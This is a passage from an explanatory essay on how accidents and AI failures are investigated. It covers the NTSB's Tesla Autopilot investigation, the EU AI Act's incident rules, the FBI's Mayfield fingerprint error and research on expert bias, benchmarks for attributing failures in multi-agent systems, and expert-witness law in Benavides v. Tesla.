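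The family also had a stake, and its claims had mixed success. Huang's relatives and a friend said that Autopilot had repeatedly steered him toward the same gore. On March 19, four days before the crash and before there was any lawsuit, he had texted the friend that it "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" (the NTSB's translation from Mandarin). The car's logs showed that Autopilot had steered left that morning and Huang had quickly corrected it, and that the same thing had happened on February 27. The logs contained no GPS positions, so investigators had to infer the location from his routine. Tesla had used Huang's complaints to show that he knew the risk, but if the complaints were accurate, they were also evidence of a recurring fault in its product.

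Huang's wife told investigators that he never played games while driving, but his phone's logs showed that a game was active during his commute on all five days of that week and was the frontmost app at the time of the crash. In the 11.5 minutes before the crash, the phone used about 204 kilobytes of data a minute, close to the 200 or so that online games typically use. The logs could not show whether he was holding the phone, so the NTSB called the distraction likely rather than certain.

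The finding about Tesla's driver monitoring is harder to test. On that stretch of road, the car would have waited three minutes before first warning the driver to put his hands on the wheel. European rules required a warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe complied. But Huang's hands went undetected for only six seconds, so the European timing would not have produced a warning either. The NTSB argues instead that Autopilot let drivers get into the habit of not paying attention for long periods. In all four Autopilot crashes the agency had investigated since 2016, the driver had stopped supervising the car. That pattern makes it plausible that the monitoring contributed to the crash, but it's less direct evidence than a log of the steering wheel turning.

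### The party system, step by step

The NTSB's arrangement for working with companies is called the party system. The rules are in part 831 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), in a version that dates from 2017, and the agency describes how it applies them in the NTSB's *The Party System*. They work as follows:

1. The investigator in charge chooses the parties. A party must be a person or organization whose employees, activities or products played some part in the accident, and it must have technical staff who can help. Nobody except the FAA has a right to join.
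2. Each company representative signs an agreement. Nobody in a legal job may serve, and neither may anyone who represents claimants or insurers.
3. Parties promptly hand over the information they obtain. If a company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must hand over those findings too. The NTSB alone decides how and when to test evidence and extract data.
4. Parties may not release information from the investigation before the NTSB does, unless the investigator in charge approves. They may share it with colleagues who need it to fix a safety problem, but they must tell the investigator about a planned fix before making it.
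5. The NTSB's group leaders write factual reports, and the parties in each group check them for accuracy. The reports then go into a public file, the docket.
6. NTSB staff write the analysis without the parties. Each party may submit its own proposed findings, probable cause and safety recommendations in writing, and these also go into the docket. The Board members then settle the final report at a public meeting, where the parties may not interact with them.

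The ban on lawyers and insurers keeps the raw evidence away from people whose job is to win or limit a claim. In the party agreement, representatives certify to the NTSB that they are there to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation. The agreement acknowledges that facts from the investigation may later be used in court.

In practice, this favors manufacturers over victims' families. A manufacturer can send engineers who also care about its legal position, but a victim's family usually has no engineers to send and no product that would qualify it as a party. The manufacturer therefore sees evidence months before the family does, and the main penalty for breaking the rules is losing that early access. Tesla risked losing access to some of the investigators' information until they published it, according to Reuters' *Tesla, NTSB clash over Autopilot investigation* (2018).

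The NTSB bans early releases because incomplete information leads people to wrong assumptions about the cause, according to its statement in KTVU's *In rare move, NTSB removes Tesla as party*. For example, a reader could have checked every number in Tesla's March 30 post against the logs, found no serious error, and still not have learned that Autopilot steered toward the barrier. Checking the published facts doesn't reveal what the company left out, and the same problem arises when a vendor publishes only its successful replays.

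Written submissions give companies a fair way to present their own explanations. Tesla could have argued in one that inattention was the sole cause, and anyone could then have compared its argument with the factual reports in the same docket. Under the rules, companies can argue for their own interests, but only after the facts have been gathered, and someone else makes the decision.

### Why juries don't see the report

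Federal law prohibits anyone from using any part of the Board's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages from that accident. In Huang's case, neither his family's lawyers nor Tesla's could show a jury the findings about Autopilot's steering or the phone game.

One reason is that an NTSB investigation is meant to prevent accidents, not to decide liability. The regulations describe it as fact-finding with no adverse parties. A jury might still treat "probable cause" as an official verdict, even though neither side could cross-examine the people who reached it. The rule also helps investigators get information from companies. If a report could decide a lawsuit worth millions, a company's lawyers would want to vet every answer its engineers gave.

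The drawback is that jurors never hear what may be the most careful account of the accident. They have to work out the cause from the underlying facts, with help from the two sides' paid experts.

### The conflict of interest, and the reply

Critics of the party system usually object that it relies on the companies with the most to lose. A RAND Corporation study of the NTSB's air-crash investigations, published around 2000, made this argument at length. The manufacturers and airlines that help with an investigation often expect to be sued over the same crash, so they have a conflict of interest even if they obey every rule. RAND recommended that the NTSB draw more on independent experts.

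Keeping companies out of the analysis only partly limits their influence on it. A company can still affect the conclusion by answering questions narrowly, or by not mentioning a test that nobody knew to ask about. The rules forbid withholding information, but the NTSB can act on a violation only if it notices one.

The argument for involving companies is that nobody else knows enough about their products. The NTSB also has only about 400 employees for roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, and could hardly employ a specialist in every aircraft engine and driver-assistance system.

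The Mountain View investigation gives this reply some support. The NTSB never established exactly why Autopilot turned left. The line on the right of the gore had faded, and Tesla's engineers suggested that the software had briefly lost track of the lane or picked up a stronger line on the left. The agency could report this explanation but had no independent way to confirm it. It still needed Tesla's technical help after expelling the company, and that help came through the office of Tesla's general counsel, even though the NTSB bars lawyers from its investigations.

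Some of those answers were still useful. The NTSB asked Tesla whether diagonal stripes in the gore would have kept the car out. Tesla could have blamed California for not painting any, but it said stripes would have made no difference to the software in Huang's car. This was a statement against interest, and the NTSB also concluded that the missing stripes probably hadn't contributed.

There is little sign that being a party led to gentler treatment in these two investigations. After Tesla left, the remaining parties were Caltrans and the Highway Patrol, and the Board blamed both for the broken attenuator. Uber remained a party throughout the Tempe investigation, and the Board still strongly criticized it. Two cases can't rule out subtler influence, though, and neither report would include facts that a company withheld.

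Better records would make investigators less dependent on manufacturers. In 2017 the NTSB asked federal regulators to define what data automated driving systems must record and make it readily available to investigators. By 2020 it had rated their response unacceptable. Its investigation of a fatal 2024 crash in Philadelphia again found no federal requirement to record such data, according to the NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations*. A standard log would at least let investigators establish what the car did without asking its manufacturer, though it wouldn't explain why a neural network selected one painted line over another.

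### The European approach: the provider investigates itself

The European Union's AI Act leaves much more to the company. Article 73 covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, the category the Act regulates most heavily. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report a death within 10 days, a disruption of infrastructure within two, and other cases within 15.

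Near misses don't count. A swerve like the one Huang corrected on March 19 would therefore go unreported under this definition, although it was the best available warning of what was coming. (Article 73 would not have covered his car in any case, because the Act leaves vehicles mainly to separate safety laws.)

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must cooperate with the authorities, who can also investigate. But no rule reserves the analysis for the authorities, as the NTSB's rules reserve it for NTSB staff, and Article 73 doesn't stop the provider from announcing its preferred explanation in the meantime. Under this system, Tesla could have begun the official investigation with the explanation in its April 10 statement.

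The main protection concerns evidence. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes, but it does not have to wait for permission. It's unclear how far this duty reaches, since a company might describe a software change as an urgent repair rather than as part of an investigation.

Nine days before the crash, Tesla released new vision software. It tried 13 times to send the update to Huang's car, but each attempt failed because of a poor connection. A year after the crash, the update was on 99.8% of Tesla's cars in the United States. The NTSB could not say whether Tesla's later software changes would have prevented the crash. Testing that would require both the old software and the new, and a company that updates everything remotely can replace every copy of the old version long before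 an investigation ends. If the company kept an untouched copy of the old version, it could repair the public version immediately without destroying the evidence.

The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and Article 73 will have little effect until those rules apply. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that EU safety laws already regulate. Companies can invite outside investigators before then, as some have, but on terms the companies negotiate.

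## The Mayfield fingerprint error and the reform of forensic science

The NTSB keeps companies out of its analysis because they have an interest in the outcome. But people without such an interest can also misread evidence when they know which answer to expect, often without noticing. Forensic scientists have studied this problem for two decades, partly because the FBI matched a fingerprint to the wrong man in 2004.

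### A print on a bag of detonators

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators and sent the FBI digital images of the fingerprints on it. Terry Green, an FBI fingerprint supervisor, marked seven features on one of the prints and searched a database covering more than 47 million people. The computer returned 20 candidates, and the fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, whose prints were on file from his military service and an arrest as a teenager.

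Green declared a match on March 19. John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified it, and a unit chief, Michael Wieners, reviewed their work and agreed. On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. The FBI's examiners did not ask why, and two days later they repeated that they were "absolutely confident" in the match.

The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6. On May 19 Kenneth Moses, an expert chosen by Mayfield's lawyers and appointed by the court, also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield went home after two weeks in custody, and the FBI withdrew the match on May 24.

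### How Green's reading changed

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published its investigation in 2006. Its investigators knew whose print it really was, which investigators of a wrong match often don't. They also had a record, which is often missing in such cases, of what Green had seen before he looked at Mayfield's prints, because he had marked those seven features for the computer search.

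Fingerprint examiners mainly compare the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Green charted 15 points that the Madrid print and Mayfield's finger seemed to share. Ten of them corresponded to real features of Daoud's finger, so Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints were very similar. The Inspector General found no published example of two people's prints sharing more than eight or nine points in sequence.

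The other five points matched nothing on Daoud's finger. They were blurred or ambiguous places in the print, and Green had marked none of them before he saw Mayfield's prints. He also changed the type or position of five of his original seven points to fit Mayfield's prints better, though he had read four of those five correctly the first time.

The Inspector General called this circular reasoning because Green used Mayfield's print to decide what the Madrid print showed, then counted the result as evidence that the two matched. If an examiner would find five extra similarities in any promising candidate's print, those five have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not count. This is a form of contextual bias, in which an expert's judgment is affected by information it should not depend on. Green needed Mayfield's print to compare the two, but not to decide what the Madrid print showed.

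Looking again at a crime-scene print with a known print beside it can help an examiner understand it better. Green matched one feature of the Madrid print to a dot on Mayfield's finger, but it was the top of a small loop, where a ridge splits and rejoins. This was clear only from Daoud's print. The danger is that an examiner will forget which features he found only on the second look, and FBI rules did not require Green to write down what he saw on the first.

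The examiners also explained away differences. The whole upper left of the Madrid print didn't match Mayfield's, so they decided it came from a separate touch, possibly by somebody else, even though the ridges ran continuously across the gap. Wieners found one pair of tiny dots "very persuasive", but the dots were missing from most of Mayfield's prints on file, including one taken on the same day as the print that had them.

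The size of the database made a close resemblance more likely. It covered 47 million people, or about 470 million fingers. If, to use an invented figure, one finger in 100 million resembled the Madrid print this closely, the database would contain four or five such fingers, and the computer search was designed to find them. Ken Smith, a postal inspection examiner, told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications while serving on a certification board, and that all but one had started with a computer search.

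### Second opinions from people who knew the first

FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification, but the verifier knew a colleague had already declared a match. The FBI assembled a panel of seven outside experts, who thought this knowledge had "tainted" the later examinations. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review, though that review was informal.

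The Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, but he did not seem to have rushed, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints. The investigators also gave weight to Moses's identical conclusion, since he was under no pressure to agree with FBI colleagues.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because Moses also knew the FBI's conclusion. He wasn't an FBI employee, but the court had asked him to review the FBI's match. His agreement is evidence against deference to colleagues as the explanation, but we can learn little from it about the effect of simply knowing their conclusion.

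Wieners also said that in thousands of identifications since he became unit chief in 2001, he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on some of the same pairs of prints after about seven months. The examiners repeated only 89.1% of their own identifications, and most changed decisions became "inconclusive". Examiners who change about one in ten of their own identifications should sometimes disagree with each other, even though casework may be easier than a test.

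By May 19, four experienced experts had agreed that the prints matched. The defense had chosen one of them, Moses, and his opinion was a kind of statement against interest because it hurt the defense. But the four experts' agreement was much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would have been, because they were all looking at the same misleading resemblance and the last three knew that somebody had already called it a match.

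### The FBI explains its own mistake

In its first explanations, the FBI blamed its own failure on the evidence from Spain. On May 24 it cited an "image of substandard quality". But the image's resolution was more than 1,000 pixels per inch, which met the FBI's own standard, and the FBI did not yet know whether Spain had a better image. The outside panel agreed unanimously that image quality was not a factor. The FBI stopped using the image-quality explanation within two days, though Green repeated it in a memo on May 27.

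FBI officials also said that the FBI laboratory had never had access to the bag. According to the unit chiefs, the position of the prints on it would have shown that one hand left them all, and so ruled out Mayfield. The Inspector General was not convinced, because the prints were spaced apart on a flattened bag. Wieners had also visited the Spanish laboratory in April without asking to see the bag.

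The FBI's third explanation was that the print was too broken up to identify anyone, so Green should have rejected it at the start. Weeks later, the FBI's own examiners identified Daoud from it, and three of them each charted about 20 points. Outside consultants said the identification was possible even with the original digital image.

The Inspector General found no intentional misconduct. It attributed the explanation that blamed image quality to a misunderstanding between examiners and managers, but noted that this explanation was attractive to the FBI. People can sincerely repeat a convenient explanation, and they are less likely to check it than an inconvenient one.

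The FBI's panel shows that outsiders can help even on restrictive terms. It met for two days, saw an FBI presentation and could not take any documents away, yet it rejected the FBI's preferred explanation. It was less convincing when it blamed the pressure of a terrorism case and the examiners' trust in the computer, because Green had searched seven other prints from the same case, under the same pressure and with the same computer, and declared no match.

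The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they made the match. By the time Spain objected, they knew that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners conceded that they might have caught the error if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from television commercials. The Inspector General concluded that what the examiners knew about Mayfield had probably contributed to their failure to reconsider the match.

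### Experts who contradict themselves

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used the Mayfield case as misleading context in a test of fingerprint experts. They recruited five experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, who had agreed to be tested at an unannounced time in the next year. Each expert received a pair of prints that they had judged a match in casework in 2000. Two other experts who knew nothing about the background confirmed that all five pairs matched.

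A colleague told each expert that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked them to ignore this and judge the prints again. Only one expert gave the same answer as before. Three said that the prints definitely did not match, and one said that there was too little information to decide.

Five people are too few to measure how common the problem is. The 95% confidence interval for four out of five is about 28% to 99%. The misleading context was also unusually strong, because it practically gave the experts the answer.

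Dror and colleagues argued that a larger sample would not have cleared the profession. Even with ten times as many experts, they said, about 10% would have changed their minds if none of the additional experts did. However, the examiners in the 2012 retest failed to repeat about 11% of their identifications when nobody had misled them, so a 10% rate would not be evidence of bias.

The actual result is much harder to explain by chance. If each expert had an 11% chance of changing an identification anyway, four or more out of five would do so less than once in a thousand tries. The changes in the retest were also mostly to "inconclusive", while three of Dror's experts reversed their answer completely. Dror's study left a longer gap between the tests, five years rather than seven months, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The experiment is good evidence that strong context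 can change an expert's answer, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often ordinary context does.

### Experts who know who is paying

Adversarial allegiance is the tendency of experts to reach findings that favor the side that hired them. It is hard to measure in real trials because lawyers choose their experts. If prosecution experts give harsher opinions, the prosecution may have looked for harsh experts. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* makes this point about field studies, which can show that opinions differ by side without showing why.

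Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, solved this problem by assigning experts to sides themselves. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two tests that estimate how dangerous an offender is, followed by paid work on what looked like a real case. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 came back for the work. A retired lawyer met each of them for about 15 minutes and told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defense. They then all scored the same offenders' files.

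Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defense's experts did on the Psychopathy Checklist, which runs from 0 to 40. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defense expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. The gap was smaller on the Static-99, the more standardized of the two tests.

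The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. The two sides' scores would still overlap a lot, and Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science that not every expert showed bias (*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*). But one short meeting was enough to produce the effect, and a company's own engineer has a salary, colleagues and perhaps stock options at stake.

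The experts did not recognize the problem in themselves. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to it, public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. Sincerity therefore offers little protection, and neither does declaring that one has considered the alternatives.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested a more formal remedy. They asked 159 people trained in judging the credibility of testimony, many of them still students, to assess a child abuse case for the defense, the victim's side or the court. Half of them completed a table comparing every piece of evidence with every hypothesis, a method developed for intelligence analysts. Who they worked for did not significantly affect their final credibility ratings, but it did affect which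 evidence they emphasized, and the table did not significantly reduce this effect. A company report that lists several hypotheses and rejects all but one may look rigorous and still be biased in which evidence it emphasizes.

### From a zero error rate to a measured one

The Inspector General noted that before Mayfield, many fingerprint examiners claimed absolute certainty and an error rate of zero. In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. The report concluded that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to be capable of consistently linking evidence to a specific person with a high degree of certainty. It recommended research on accuracy and bias, laboratories independent of the police, and a new federal institute to oversee the field, but Congress never created the institute.

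Measuring examiners' accuracy requires prints whose true sources are known. In a black-box study, researchers give examiners pairs of such prints and count the wrong answers without asking how the examiners reached them. In the best-known example, published in 2011 by Ulery's team at the FBI and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs. They wrongly matched prints from different people about 0.1% of the time and wrongly excluded the true source about 7.5% of the time.

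In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) assessed which forensic methods had foundational validity, meaning that tests with known answers had shown that the method works and how often it errs. According to *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025), PCAST looked for methods whose examiners repeat their own answers, agree with one another, and are right under realistic conditions. It found foundational validity for fingerprint analysis and for DNA analysis of samples from one person or simple mixtures, but not for analysis of bite marks, firearms, footwear or hair.

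PCAST relied on two fingerprint studies, and their results were far apart:

| Study | False matches among conclusive answers | Estimated rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Noblis, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade police, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |

The upper bound shows how high the true error rate might plausibly be. PCAST wanted courts to hear it because a study that found only six errors could easily have found more by chance. Many of the Miami-Dade errors may have been clerical. Excluding those lowers the estimate to 1 in 137 and the upper bound to 1 in 73, but clerical errors can also happen in real cases.

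A small false-match rate can matter a lot when an examiner makes many comparisons. Suppose the true source is missing from the database, as Daoud was, and the examiner carefully compares all 20 candidates. At 1 in 306 per comparison, the chance of at least one false match is about 6%.

The error rate also depends on how researchers count "inconclusive" answers. The FBI study's six errors are 0.15% of all comparisons of usable prints from different people, but 0.17% of the conclusive ones. The gap can be wider in other fields. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) objected to a handwriting study that divided 114 false matches by all 3,713 decisions and reported 3.1%. Excluding the inconclusive answers gives 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) replied in *Reply to Kukucka* that they had reported both rates, and that an inconclusive answer counted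 as neither an error nor a success. Readers can use either rate if they know how it treats inconclusive answers.

### The Justice Department's objections

The Justice Department rejected PCAST's advice on which forensic evidence courts should admit, a question covered by the rules on expert witnesses. The FBI complained that PCAST had ignored many published studies. PCAST asked for the studies and reported in January 2017 that the department had none to add. Later that year, the department let its advisory commission on forensic science expire.

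In January 2021 the department published a fuller rebuttal. It denied that comparing patterns is a form of measurement, that only PCAST's preferred study design can validate a method, and that black-box studies are the only way to establish an error rate.

The first objection is mostly about labels, because an examiner who says two prints match can be wrong whether or not the comparison counts as measurement. The second has some merit. Quigley-McBride and Blackall also think the field has relied too heavily on a few black-box studies and dismissed good smaller ones. But unlike the department, they conclude that the field still hasn't fully established the foundational validity of fingerprint examination.

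The concern about error rates also has some merit, because an average can describe an individual case badly. Only five of the 169 examiners in the FBI study made a false match. Error rates also vary with the difficulty of the prints, and *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* describes an attempt to predict that difficulty from measurable features of the images. These are good reasons to measure error rates in more detail. Without measurement, people guess. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* cites an earlier survey of 183 forensic examiners in which 79% could give no source for their estimate of their own field's error rate.

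### Recording the first reading

Sequential unmasking is a more direct response to what happened to Green. It controls the order in which an examiner receives information:

1. A case manager, who knows the whole file, gives the examiner only the evidence from the scene and any facts needed to interpret it, such as the surface it was on.
2. The examiner records what the evidence shows and how clear each feature is.
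3. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and makes the comparison. Any change to the first reading goes into the record, with a reason.
4. Other relevant information follows only when it is needed, and the examiner records its effect.
5. A second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first answer.

This allows examiners to change their minds in good faith. If Green had followed it, a reviewer could have seen that five of the 15 points were new and that five of the original seven had changed. The ten points shared with Daoud would still have been there, because it can't remove a real resemblance.

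The FBI has adopted much of this. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) reports that FBI examiners had to analyze a crime-scene print and document the analysis before looking at any known print. The FBI also had a written procedure for blind verification. Some other laboratories did not require examiners to analyze and document the crime-scene print first.

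The newest large accuracy study tests the kind of comparison that Green got wrong. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) gave 156 examiners 100 pairs each, using candidates from searches of the FBI's current database. They reported a false positive rate of 0.29%, or about 1 in 345. They also released the examiners' answers, so To and Cuellar (2026) could summarize them in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. Public data matters because the FBI helped produce the study and has a stake in the result.

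The examiners also knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful or more willing to answer "inconclusive". A few laboratories avoid this by mixing mock cases into ordinary work. Quigley-McBride and Blackall raise the deeper problem that examiners do not share one standard procedure. The studies therefore measure a mixture of personal methods, and nobody can tell which method produced the low error rate. As of 2025, the field had evidence that its experts were usually right but could explain much less about why.

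### An error rate for explanations of AI failures

The people who explain AI failures have less evidence of their own accuracy than fingerprint examiners had in 2011. When a vendor concludes that the operator was at fault, readers seldom know how often that vendor's investigators are right in tests where someone else already knows the answer.

Researchers have begun to measure how accurately language models can identify the source of an AI failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from the logs of 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Human experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. Language models then read the logs and tried to identify both. The best method for identifying the agent was right in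 about 54% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in about 14%.

That is better than guessing, which would find the decisive step in a 50-step log only 2% of the time. But if three agents were involved and the tool's wrong answers were split evenly between the two that weren't responsible, it would name a given agent 54% of the time when that agent was responsible and 23% of the time when it wasn't. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. The vendor's bare admission of a model fault in the earlier deleted-database example had a ratio of 4, and even PCAST's cautious bound for a fingerprint match gives a ratio in the hundreds.

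Accuracy rose quickly after that. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) had a model work out a possible cause, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This method found the decisive step in about 47% of the logs from automatically built systems and 29% of those from hand-built ones. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on failures whose causes were known from planting faults and replaying runs with corrections, and that model beat much larger commercial ones on Who&When. Newer general-purpose models may well do better. These figures are for software reading a log, not for a company's engineers, who can run tests and question colleagues.

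The known answers are also less certain for AI failures than for fingerprints. A print has one source, but the Mountain View crash involved both Autopilot's steering and Huang's inattention, and a benchmark that allowed only one cause would have had to leave one of them out. In Who&When, the answer is the earliest correctable step. This is a reasonable convention, but an agent's early error may matter less than the lack of a safeguard to catch it. Replaying a run once with a step corrected isn't conclusive either, because the new run may succeed by luck.

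Planted faults give firmer answers. A tester could take 100 failures, half caused by a wrong instruction from the operator and half by a fault in the model, and give investigators the records without the causes. Suppose a vendor's team correctly identifies 48 of the 50 operator errors but only 30 of the 50 model faults. Its overall accuracy is 78%, but that figure doesn't show the direction of its mistakes, which is what a customer most needs to know. The team says "operator error" in 96% of the cases where that is true and 40% of those where it is false, a likelihood ratio of only 2.4. When it says "model fault", the ratio is 0.60 / 0.04, or 15.

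The tester could also repeat Murrie's experiment by telling half the investigators that they work for the vendor and the other half that they work for the customer. This would be easy with an AI investigator, since the same model can read the same log hundreds of times with only the client's name changed.

The Justice Department's objection to averages would apply more strongly here. AI systems, unlike fingerprints, change from year to year, and a team that is good at working out why an AI deleted a database may be poor at working out why a chatbot gave bad advice. Testers would need to update the tests regularly and report results separately for different kinds of failure.

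Companies can adopt the easier reforms before an error rate is known. An engineer can write down what the logs show before hearing management's theory, and predict the result of a replay before running it. A second engineer can then review the same logs, mixed with logs from failures whose causes are already known, without seeing the first engineer's conclusion.

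## Benavides v. Tesla and the rules for admitting expert witnesses

In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's records and question its experts under oath, which outsiders to an AI failure can seldom do. Each side also chooses and pays its own experts, who are therefore prone to the adversarial allegiance that Murrie and his colleagues measured. To deal with this, American courts have a judge decide whether an expert's reasoning is good enough for a jury to hear, and the jurors then decide whether to believe it. Both stages mattered in *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla in August 2025 to pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

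### How judges screen experts

The modern approach comes from three Supreme Court decisions. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Many courts had until then asked only whether scientists generally accepted an expert's method. The Supreme Court told judges to assess the method's reliability themselves, and suggested four questions:

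- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Has it gone through peer review and publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do experts in the field generally accept it?

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with a history of smoking blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, toxic chemicals found in electrical transformers. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that developed tumors after huge doses of PCBs. The Court held that a judge may reject an expert's conclusion if only the expert's "ipse dixit" (Latin for "he himself said it") connects it to the data. A good study and a well-qualified expert are not enough if the study doesn't support the expert's conclusion.

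*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this scrutiny to engineers and other technical experts. As in many disputes about AI, the question was whether the maker or the user was at fault. A worn tire had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's tire expert looked for four signs that the owner had driven on the tire while it was underinflated or overloaded. If he found fewer than two, he would blame a defect. He found traces of several, dismissed each as insignificant, and blamed a defect. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude him. The FBI's examiners explained away the differences between two fingerprints in much the same way.

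Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence codifies these principles. Since December 2023, it has explicitly required the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and uses reliable methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Judges were already supposed to require this, but the committee that drafts the rules said that many judges had wrongly left juries to decide whether an expert had a sufficient basis and had applied the methods reliably. An expert can meet the standard and still be wrong, because it applies to the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

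### How interest enters

None of Daubert's four questions concerns who is paying the expert. Judges generally leave it to the jury to decide how much an expert's bias should count against the testimony, and they may not exclude an expert merely because they doubt the expert's credibility. Federal rules require hired experts to disclose their pay and the cases they have testified in over the previous four years. The other side's lawyers can then ask about both in front of the jury.

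The main exception came in 1995, when *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Judge Alex Kozinski considered it very significant whether the experts had formed their opinions through independent research or for the lawsuit. Experts who had formed them for the lawsuit needed other objective evidence that their method was sound, such as peer review. This is sensible, because a scientist who reached a conclusion before anyone was suing had less reason to slant it.

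This works better for drugs than for accidents, because nobody can study a particular crash before it happens. Kozinski recognized a similar problem with fingerprint analysis and other fields that exist largely to serve the courts. For an AI failure, it would be fairer to ask whether the *method* is older than the dispute. An engineer who follows an established procedure for reading logs has less freedom to favor the client than one who invents a procedure after seeing the logs.

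The same ruling also connected general causation to specific causation with some arithmetic. Suppose that a drug multiplies the risk of an injury by *r*. Among people who took the drug and suffered the injury, the share who would otherwise have escaped it is roughly

(*r* − 1) / *r*

If the drug raises the risk by a quarter, *r* is 1.25 and the share is 20%. The share passes 50% only when *r* exceeds 2, so the Ninth Circuit required evidence that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk. The formula assumes that the plaintiff is typical of the people in the studies, and it leaves out cases where the drug only made an injury happen sooner.

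England's Civil Procedure Rules address interest more directly by giving experts a duty to help the court that overrides any obligation to the people who hired them. Experts' reports must set out the substance of their instructions, and the court can order both sides to share one expert. These rules make deliberate advocacy riskier but probably do less about sincere bias, since the experts in Murrie's experiment came to favor their clients without noticing. A shared expert has no side to favor, but there may be nobody else with the knowledge to catch that expert's mistakes.

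### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured, according to Electrek.

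The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out most of the agreed facts. In it, Judge Beth Bloom decided what the experts could tell the jury. McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking," and told police that he had dropped his phone and run the stop sign. These were statements against interest, made shortly after the crash. They are excellent evidence that he was distracted but poor evidence about whether Autopilot contributed, which he was in no position to know.

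Tesla said that McGee was the sole cause. He had overridden the cruise control by holding down the accelerator, and the car had displayed a message that it would not brake. He also admitted knowing it was his job to watch the road. In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no car could have prevented the crash in 2019.

The victims' side accepted that McGee was at fault and had already settled with him, but argued that Tesla was at fault too. Autopilot had worked on a road that was unsuitable for it according to Tesla's own manual, and it used the force on the steering wheel to measure the driver's attention. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, yet it gave no audible warning. Autopilot had also kept steering after the message about braking appeared 66 seconds before the crash.

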